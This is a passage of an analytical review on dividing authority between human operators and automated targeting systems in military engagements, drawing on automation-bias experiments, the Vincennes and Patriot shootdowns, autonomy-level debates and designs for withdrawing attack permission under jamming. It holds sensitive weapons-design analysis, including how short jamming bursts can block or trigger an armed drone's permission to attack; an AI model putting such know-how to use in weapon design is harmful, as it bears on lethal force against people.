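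*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a split at roughly this boundary. The computer found and identified targets, while the participant, acting as a pilot, controlled weapon release. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task with this split than under full automation. That suggests they stayed more alert, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a misidentified target.

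### How often people follow wrong advice

The largest experiment on a military task used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

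Horowitz and Kahn found that people with almost no background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little more background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. If the pattern reflects learning, a short introductory course might make operators more trusting before it makes them more careful. But the differences may have other causes, because they measured the background people already had and didn't train anyone.

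*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds per picture. The advice was right half the time, and its source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

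For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide. They estimated that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. These figures understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, because participants who had already given the wrong answer could not switch to it but still count in the total. If cadets began with the right answer 77% of the time, as they did in the practice round, they abandoned it for the AI's wrong answer in about 11% of those cases.

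The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

The comparison can't establish that military training explains the cadets' better result. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The public sample also got only 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to doubt their own judgement. The statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, but not for the year. The cadets' result also rests on few events, as the researchers counted only 20 cases in which cadets followed wrong advice.

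Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as a sign of algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to use a machine's output. I'd be wary of basing a training programme on that figure, because it seems to count people who already agreed with the advice.

The percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. By that count, roughly nine in ten people who received correct advice "rejected" it, but most of them had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

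Participants were much easier to sway in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first experiment used 135 people from a university sample, and the second used 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

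The robot's opinion was random. It had warned participants that it could be wrong, but nobody told them how often. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than guessing, in the second.

These results probably differ from the cadets' in large part because of what people could check. The cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had disappeared, and they never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. Those who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Given that belief,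 deferring was fairly reasonable, but the belief was false and nothing in the task could correct it.

In both experiments, participants also gave their own judgement before seeing the machine's. With programs that nominate targets, such as Lavender, the officer starts from the machine's answer, so the experiments may understate automation bias in that kind of work.

People may not use machine advice the way they say they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, no participant who had a robot adviser described following it blindly, and several wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals. People may well be more sceptical of machine advice on moral questions than on identifying aircraft. But Holbrook and colleagues recorded participants' decisions, which are better evidence of reliance than written comments.

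### What the experiments show about time

Most of these experiments imposed time pressure without measuring its effect. To measure it, researchers would have to give comparable people the same task with different amounts of time.

| Experiment | Time available | Did time pressure vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Rovira and colleagues | A short deadline for each decision | No |
| *Displaying Contextual Information* | Rerouting at short notice | Overall task demand varied |
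| Kahn and colleagues, with the same task as Horowitz and Kahn | Ten or seven seconds per picture | Yes, but the visibility of the aircraft varied too |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 0.65 seconds per image, then unlimited time to decide | No |

Holbrook's participants could deliberate for as long as they liked and still deferred to the machine's advice, so more time doesn't help much when people have nothing left to examine.

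In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) varied the pace of work. One operator supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time, and plans changed either rarely or often. The operator had one of four levels of support, ranging from manual planning to "management by exception", in which the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it.

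The veto produced the best results on several measures, but drones also destroyed more friendly targets. A force choosing by overall score alone would have picked the arrangement with the most serious errors.

The worst results came from a level of automation that Mitchell and colleagues had expected to help. It predicted when the operator would have too much to do and suggested ways to reduce the workload. Operators tried to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed. Most of the delay in the experiment arose because operators had lost track of the situation, and the researchers concluded that this limits how many vehicles one person can supervise.

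### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by the ship's Aegis system. The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport, and others then reported a descent that the data did not show. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of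 a possible threat.

Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and code, but people still had to work out what they meant. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had played a large part, so the crew seem to have misread correct information more than rejected a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, but their statement that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner goes further than the investigation's findings.

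A better display might have helped, but more human control would not have, since people already controlled the decision. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so an operator had to read successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigation recommended making altitude available on the large screens. If everybody had seen a plain indication that the aircraft was climbing, it would have contradicted the report of a descent, although a crew certain of an attack might still have explained it away.

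### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Unlike in the Vincennes case, the machine's classification was wrong both times.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification system gave no friendly reply, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. ARI puts the time at ten seconds. The difference matters because a minute may be enough for one useful check.

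The board found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms, and that the battery lacked a proper communications link to its headquarters. Narrower rules might have prevented the false alarm. A crew trained to question the classification could have asked someone else or held fire a little longer, and the aircraft's path would probably then have changed enough for Patriot to reclassify it. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

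In the second case, the system displayed the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the people in charge of the battery treated it as one. A real missile would have left them a few minutes at most to respond. Better tracking data was the most direct remedy, and checking the track against the flight plans of friendly aircraft might have exposed the error.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine ballistic missile engagements, compared with some 41,000 friendly flights. If Patriot had mistaken just one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real engagements. The board recommended more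 operator involvement, and new displays, software and training to support it.

In *The Human Side of Automation*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) note that in that war Patriot also successfully intercepted ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. They attribute the shootdowns of friendly aircraft to misclassified tracks. They also argue that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one, and that supervisors tend to lose their skills and their grasp of the situation. Telling supervisors to take more control in the last minute achieves little unless training and displays have prepared them for it.

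### What follows for each stage

In surveillance, a machine can do most of the sorting, because the evidence against automation is weakest where it only gathers and organises information. A more serious gap in the evidence is that the experiment by Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because people always received advice before they could correct anything. This makes random checks of the material the machine discards more important.

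During tracking, the display should show how the object's behaviour has changed as well as its current label. A crew can check a label such as "anti-radiation missile" or "F-14" against the object's altitude and speed over the last minute, but only if they can read that data at a glance. The display should also show whether the label came from a person, a transponder or a rule about flight paths.

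For the decision to attack, the evidence favours giving people the facts first and a recommendation later, if at all. One way is to have operators commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest such interventions and cite an experiment in which they reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals. Committing first takes time, so it suits a strike on a parked truck much better than defence against a missile. When there isn't time, the Patriot cases suggest putting the effort into the firing rules beforehand.

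The experiments also show why a force should measure how many wrong proposals its own reviewers catch. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 90% of them is worth having as long as the delay loses no more than 47% of opportunities. If the reviewer catches 40%, that limit drops to about 25%. The experiments give no reason to favor either catch rate for an untested crew.

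After an attack, an analyst usually has enough time to judge the damage before seeing the software's assessment. Review can also give operators the feedback that Holbrook's participants lacked. Operators who learn which of the machine's past identifications were wrong can use that to decide when to trust it.

### What laboratories cannot show about crews in combat

None of these experiments tested an experienced weapon crew in combat. The cadets were taking an introductory course and received a small amount of course credit for participating, and 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Trained crews know their equipment and would probably recognise some errors that a student would miss, but training can also teach crews to trust the machine, as it did with Patriot.

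Laboratory aids are usually wrong far more often than a force would accept in a weapon. Half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, an operator who sees 20 proposals a day will see a wrong one about every five days. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The rates of these errors measured in laboratories may therefore be too low for a good system, even if they are too high for a well-trained crew.

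Fear and responsibility are even harder to reproduce. A real operator may expect to die if they hold fire, or to face an inquiry if they shoot down an airliner. These pressures could make them more or less likely to accept the machine's answer. Operators also work in teams, where a second person may catch a mistake or, as on the Vincennes, repeat it until everyone believes it.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their argument is a good reason not to apply the 8% or 58% figures to an air-defence battery. It is a weaker reason to ignore the difference between wrong facts and wrong recommendations, which has appeared in more than one task and has a plausible explanation. Exercises with planted errors would produce evidence closer to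 real operations, provided that crews used their own equipment and met the errors too rarely to expect them.

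## How does allocation by phase compare with fixed autonomy levels?

The experiments on machine advice suggest that a force should give software more authority over gathering information than over choosing an action. A fixed stage profile and adaptive allocation both allow this, but a single-level scheme doesn't. Arguments about "fixed levels" often fail to distinguish these schemes. The case for varying authority between stages is much stronger than the case for changing it during a mission, so it helps to consider the two separately.

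### What fixed levels make easier

Fixed autonomy levels are easy to teach. A crew whose system always needs consent learns that the system will not act until somebody approves, however confusing the situation becomes. After an accident, investigators who know the level also know who was supposed to decide.

A fixed scale is also easy to write into a contract or a regulation. The standards body SAE has one for cars, and defenders of levels cite it as evidence that such scales are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that SAE's scale excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both can take over part of the driving.

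The clearest advantage of fixed settings is that they need less testing. Suppose each of an engagement's four stages can be under consent or a veto. A system with fixed settings has one combination to test, while an adaptive system that can use every combination has 16, with 240 possible switches from one to another. Testers who want 95% confidence that a certain fault affects fewer than 2% of cases need 149 clean trials, or 2,384 to show this separately for all 16 combinations. Designers would probably forbid most of the combinations, which would reduce testing but also give up some flexibility.

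A fixed stage profile keeps nearly all these advantages. The crew must learn up to four rules instead of one and know which stage they are in, but testers still examine only one combination of levels. Simplicity is therefore a good reason to keep the profile fixed during a mission, but a weak reason to give the search and the attack the same level.

### The Defense Science Board's objection to levels

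The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommends that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them of little help to designers. It thought they drew attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together, and wrongly implied that a class of vehicles could operate at one level for a whole mission. The task force noted that a system can be at several levels at once, as the four-function model allows.

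The board wanted designers to state which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, and to let that division vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved (vehicle operator, team leader or mission commander). The surroundings and the required response time could also justify a change. Designers would also have to state the trade-offs they made. For example, a plan that is ideal for the expected conditions may fail badly in others.

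This supports varying authority during a mission, but offers little guidance on how to divide an engagement, because the board's phases were the beginning, middle and end of a mission. The board noted that developers had mostly automated the routine middle, such as flying a planned route, and had neglected proven tools such as automatic take-off and landing. It based its conclusions on a review of existing systems and research, and did not run an experiment comparing its framework with fixed levels.

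A designer who follows the board's advice still needs terms, such as consent and veto, to describe what happens at each point. Those terms are themselves levels of autonomy, so a stage profile is a set of levels. The board's criticism is most convincing when applied to assigning a single level to the whole machine.

### The dispute among researchers

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on automation research. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes the issue's opening article, by the engineer David Kaber. Christopher Wickens, Mica Endsley, Christopher Miller, and Jamieson and Skraaning also took part in the debate.

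Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but wanted to improve the levels and keep using them. Jamieson and Skraaning report his view that levels are convenient and that designers should be reluctant to discard them without a replacement. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), Kaber calls for descriptions of how people respond to different levels, which could support finer scales. Wickens, who helped devise the model that splits automation into four functions, also defends the approach. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others would answer some of Kaber's concerns.

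Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied automation in simulated process plants for about 20 years, think more detail won't help. They reexamined the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, selected the four that used people other than students, and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. If levels predict performance, these five experiments should show a similar pattern.

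Studies of trained operators disagree on whether more automation improves routine performance. In an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues (2009), military personnel planned routes for simulated drones, and more automation went with worse routine performance, with a correlation of −0.82. The correlation was 1 for airline pilots, the best possible result for automation, and zero for air traffic controllers, nuclear operators and active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario. The nuclear operators understood the situation better with more automation, whereas the meta-analysis found overall that more automation went with poorer understanding.

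These numbers look more precise than they are, because the meta-analysis's method ignores the size of the differences. With three levels, the result is −0.82 if less automation does better in two of the three comparisons and the other shows no significant difference. A zero means the experimenters found no significant difference, which can easily happen in a small study of specialists even if the levels do matter. The five results are a good reason to distrust general predictions based on levels, but they don't show that levels have no effect.

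Jamieson and Skraaning also describe how some industries tried levels and gave them up. A report for the US aviation regulator found that several airlines had begun with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots, but later revised it because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways that don't fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody did.

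Their argument also creates a difficulty for allocation by stage. They warn that researchers who define separate scales for each stage or function, or let the levels adapt, may end up describing individual systems without being able to predict anything about the next system. Designers might learn nothing about a ship's missile defence from a profile that works for a drone that hunts radar trucks.

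That is a serious problem for a general theory, but less so for a force that has to decide about one weapon and can test it with its own crews. Such a force needs levels mainly to label what happens if the operator does nothing, and those labels can be useful even if they predict very little about workload or accuracy.

### Proposals to vary authority by phase

Some proposals divide authority by the kind of mental work. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but a moderate level for decisions unless the software is perfectly reliable, which it rarely is. They mention THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles, as a fielded system with different levels for different functions. It automates most of the information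 work and the choice of action, but a person controls whether the action goes ahead. THAAD therefore automates the decision more than their advice would suggest.

The US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft proposed varying autonomy by mission phase. Annett and Giordano (2025), two researchers at the US National Defense University, make a more specific proposal in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They would give software more latitude in collecting intelligence and classifying sensor data, but require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and attacking targets. They accept that this takes time but think the delay allows better judgement about civilian harm and the law.

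The experiments on machine advice support a division close to this one. This division is weakest at the boundary between classifying and designating, because a score threshold can turn a classification directly into a designation.

In April 2026, the same researchers published a five-level scale in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). They present the views in it as their own, not the university's.

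| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Combines data, recognises patterns and makes recommendations | Decides directly |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes the possible courses of action | Keeps the main authority but relies on the system |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watches and can intervene |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts by itself within defined missions | Sets the design and authorises the mission beforehand |
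| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action |

Level 3 resembles a veto and level 4 resembles preauthorisation. A designer could assign a different level to each stage, such as level 3 for the search and level 1 for the attack, although the scale itself doesn't do this. Annett and Giordano treat the levels as adjustable. They want deeper human involvement when the risk is high and would allow more autonomy when time is short.

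They don't explain what to do when an engagement is both risky and urgent. Suppose an apparent missile is 30 seconds from a ship but may be an airliner. The risk calls for deeper human involvement, while the urgency calls for more machine autonomy. They propose compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds, but these work only if someone has time to use them. A commander would need to know whether risk or urgency takes priority, or have limits that settle the question before the mission.

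By May their emphasis had changed. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026) argues that a request to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late, because the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person few real choices. Requiring approval of every earlier step would slow operations too much, so they propose building the commander's intent and limits into the software.

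The criticism is sound, and it also applies to the critics' own earlier proposal. Suppose a drone finds five trucks, moves to where it can see only two of them and asks which one to attack. The operator has full authority over the attack but may never learn about the other three. Approval at the end is still useful, since the operator can refuse both trucks, but it isn't sufficient. A better division of authority would keep that approval and also limit what the drone does beforehand, for instance by requiring it to report every candidate before it moves towards any of them.

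Their new model is harder to assess. It treats a system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast changes. Slow components, such as the commander's intent, stay in place, while a weighting function strengthens or weakens the fast reactions depending on the circumstances. But turning a camera and releasing a missile can both be fast reactions, and a force would want very different controls on them because their consequences differ so much. The weighting function could account for this difference, but the controls would then depend mainly on the choice of weights, and the article contains no values or tests.

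### Experiments that changed the automation during a mission

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared three arrangements in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Sixteen young adults each supervised a drone and a ground robot for 12 missions of five minutes. They identified targets that the drone found, sent the robot around obstacles and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever a unit on the map changed position.

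In the manual arrangement, participants had no help. In the static one, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive one, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the four map changes up to that point.

| Result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
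| Workload as participants rated it, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between static and adaptive automation was statistically significant for map changes and workload, but not for the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that automated help works better when it responds to how the individual is doing.

The experiment supports this conclusion less well than the table suggests. Participants did badly enough to trigger the software in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and in those they got the same help at the same moment as in the static arrangement. Even if going without help in the other four had raised those participants' scores from zero to 100%, the average would have risen by about six percentage points, but the actual gap was 15. The results were also the same when the researchers left those participants out. Something other than the choice of when to help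 must account for most of the gap, and the experiment does not identify it.

The advantage of automation over manual work is much more convincing, since people noticed roughly twice the share of map changes with static automation. But the mission ended with a completed map, so the experiment can't show how participants would have handled a decision to attack. It also didn't test what happens when the target recognition software is wrong.

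An older experiment gives better evidence for adaptation because the two arrangements it compared provided help at different times, though it did not involve weapons. As Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report, Hilburn and colleagues (1997) gave military air traffic controllers a tool that advised on the best descent path for each aircraft. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

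In both experiments the automation responded to how busy or successful the operator was, not to the stage of an engagement. These triggers can conflict with allocation by stage. An operator is probably busiest when several attack decisions arrive together, so a rule based on workload would hand decisions to the machine when a stage profile would keep them with a person. Adaptation to workload therefore needs a limit on which tasks it may transfer. For example, the software could take over the search and the radio messages to give the operator more time for the attack decisions.

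An automated system can also respond to events, which is closer to allocation by stage. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of an aircraft that activates all its defences when an enemy weapon sequence begins. Planners can tie such triggers to doctrine before a mission, but they have to anticipate the events. The triggers also don't depend on how the operator is coping.

### What a direct test would need

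None of these experiments compared allocation by stage with a single autonomy level for the whole engagement. To do that, researchers would have to give comparable crews the same simulated engagements and the same software, with the same errors. Some crews would work under consent or a veto throughout, while others would use a fixed stage profile or adaptive allocation. The main results would be the numbers of wrong attacks and missed targets, because the worst errors can be hard to see in an overall score.

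Such a test would need many proposals. Suppose crews under a veto let through 40% of the software's wrong proposals, and crews with a stage profile let through 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 82 wrong proposals under each arrangement, even if every decision were independent. If only one proposal in 20 is wrong, so that crews don't come to expect errors, that means about 1,640 proposals per arrangement. A force could spread them over a year of ordinary exercises, which might be easier than running one large trial.

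### Confusion and late handovers

A change in authority can confuse people about what will happen if they do nothing. Suppose a drone switches from needing the operator's consent to attacking unless the operator vetoes it, because a truck's radar has locked onto a friendly aircraft. An operator who misses the change will think the drone is waiting for consent when it is about to fire. An operator can also make the opposite error and leave a target unattacked by expecting the drone to act on its own. A display could reduce both risks by showing what will happen, such as "will attack in 20 seconds", instead of the mode's name.

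The alert itself may cause an operator to miss other changes. Before their main experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues tested 16 other participants without automation. The participants noticed 35.2% of map changes while identifying targets, but only 13.3% when a change coincided with a flashing signal that the robot had stopped and needed attention. A flashing message about a handover could distract an operator in the same way, when they need a current picture of the situation.

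Somebody also has to decide when to switch. Operators may find the software unpredictable if it decides, but deciding themselves gives them one more task when they are already busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that adaptive systems should at first leave the authority with the operator, either by asking permission to take over a task or by announcing that they will do so unless the operator objects. Their proposal allows automatic switches for certain actions that protect the crew. For an attack, asking permission is safer than announcing, since a busy operator may not object in time.

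Handovers often come too late because the system takes time to detect that one is needed. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, measures of an operator's performance can lag by tens of seconds to many minutes. In the drone and robot experiment, the software waited two and a half minutes before judging whether a participant needed help. A missile with a flight time of 40 seconds would have landed before then. Measures of heart rate or brain activity could be faster, but in 2007 nobody had shown that they worked reliably in rough field conditions.

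A handover can also add work at a bad moment. Airline pilots sometimes have to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. A drone that hands tracking back to its operator just before an attack would similarly make the operator reconstruct the situation while deciding whether to attack. If there isn't time for both, the drone should keep following the truck and delay the attack.

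A fixed stage profile also has handovers, but they come at set points, so the crew can practise them. The boundaries between stages still need careful definition because the stages overlap. One workable rule is to apply the stricter setting during an overlap, so a drone that is both tracking and attacking still needs whatever approval the attack requires.

### Removing permission quickly and restoring it slowly

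A setting that depends on a threshold can also be unstable. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes an armed drone that may attack within limits a commander has approved. When jamming cuts its link and disturbs its navigation, the drone correctly gives up its permission to attack. If the software restores that permission as soon as a value crosses the threshold, such as when a clean position reading arrives or the link briefly returns, the drone may switch back and forth between being allowed to attack and not.

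Small random errors are enough to cause this. Suppose the drone may attack only while its confidence in the identification is above 80%. The evidence supports a confidence of 78%, but each reading varies around that value with a standard deviation of three points. About a quarter of the readings will be above the threshold. At ten independent readings a second, the drone will regain permission to attack, on average, less than half a second after losing it.

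Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." If any required condition fails, the system loses the permission at once. It regains the permission only with sustained valid evidence, independent confirmation, new input from an operator or some combination of these. Thermostats work in a similar way, switching on and off at different temperatures so that they don't switch constantly.

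In the example, independent errors would almost never satisfy a rule requiring two seconds of unbroken readings above 80%. But real errors aren't independent. Smoke or a decoy can push every reading in the same direction for much longer, and an enemy who knows the rule can deliberately satisfy it. Independent confirmation therefore seems more important than a longer wait.

Oktenli proposes that designers list the evidence required for each kind of action, treating navigating, nominating a target, tracking it, recommending an attack and carrying one out separately. This is a form of allocation by stage, since a drone could lose its permission to attack but keep its permission to track. A restored permission would depend on the evidence that justified it, and would lapse if the track, the navigation data or the software version changed before the attack. Testers would then try to make the system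 restore permissions too early, for example with pulses of jamming, and record its permissions throughout.

One objection is that an enemy could jam continuously to create an area where these weapons can't attack. Oktenli replies that full permission would not defeat the jamming and would only allow the weapon to attack while uncertain. He would plan useful actions for a jammed weapon, such as continuing to track the target, moving, relaying data or returning to a set area. Some weapons could still attack certain targets if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

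His reply justifies holding fire when the evidence is too weak, but it doesn't remove the sanctuary. It also leaves out a drawback of slow recovery. If jamming interrupts the evidence for one second in every 30, a weapon that recovers instantly has permission to fire 97% of the time. If it needs ten clean seconds to recover, the figure falls to 63%. If the interruption comes every ten seconds, the weapon never recovers, although the enemy is jamming only a tenth of the time. The rule stops an enemy from using short clean intervals to trigger an attack, but it also lets the enemy easily prevent one with short bursts of jamming.

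That may be acceptable for a drone that searches for trucks near a town, but it could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence needs different recovery conditions and does not propose one number for every weapon. His article is an argument about design and contains no trial results, so the right waiting time for any particular weapon is still unknown.

### A simulation of changing authority

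*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) uses a different kind of rule, in which authority changes gradually. It simulates an invented operation in a coastal city. A cyberattack would disable the enemy's air defences for an hour, but it might also cut hospital data links and controls on shipping. During a one-hour planning period, a person and an AI system assess whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

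The simulation follows six quantities, including the person's expertise, their workload and the AI's competence. The rule for the AI's authority is

rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust is the person's trust in the AI, and shared awareness measures how far the two have the same picture of the situation. At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35, so the terms are

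0.180 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.180

Authority therefore rises by 0.18 per unit of time. At these values, uncertainty only cancels the contribution of shared awareness, although Maathuis and Cools describe it as a brake that automatically withdraws autonomy. With trust and awareness unchanged, uncertainty would have to exceed 1.07 before authority began to fall. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the starting values suggest, even complete uncertainty would not reduce authority. At the current level of uncertainty, authority would fall only if the weight on uncertainty were about three times as large.

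The rule also sets how fast authority changes but doesn't limit how much authority a given level of trust allows. If the starting conditions stayed constant, authority would climb from 0.20 to 1 in about four and a half units of time, even though trust never rose above 0.40. A safer rule would cap authority at each level of trust, so that moderate trust allowed only moderate authority.

In the simulation, authority rises gradually for about 30 minutes and then collapses, which Maathuis and Cools attribute to a loss of trust under high uncertainty. In their equations, uncertainty affects trust indirectly, by reducing the AI's competence. This slows the withdrawal of authority and lets high trust compensate for poor evidence. Under Oktenli's rule, trust could not compensate for a failed condition. That seems right for an attack, since people may trust a system most just before they discover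 it is wrong.

The simulated operation meets the test for acceptable civilian harm for only 44% of the hour, so the planners should delay, change or abandon it. The 44% figure depends on weights and starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose. No people took part, and nobody measured how quickly trust grows or how much workload an officer can handle. The operation also ends at the planning stage, so the simulation can't compare authority in a search with authority in an attack.

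They regard the result as evidence that the model is effective because it reproduces the behaviour expected from doctrine. But they built withdrawal under uncertainty into the equations, so its appearance in the output is weak evidence that real teams would behave this way. A simulation of this kind can reveal the consequences of a rule before anyone builds it, and this one helps to show that a brake does not work at the starting values. The printed equation for workload has another problem. In it, giving the AI more authority makes the person's workload rise faster, although the accompanying explanation describes autonomy as reducing it.

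Researchers could test how much the 44% depends on the chosen numbers by running the simulation thousands of times with different weights. If the operation failed the test under nearly all plausible weights, the conclusion would be fairly robust within the model. To learn whether the model describes real teams, researchers would have to estimate the weights from officers' decisions in one set of exercises and check whether the equations predicted the officers' decisions in another.
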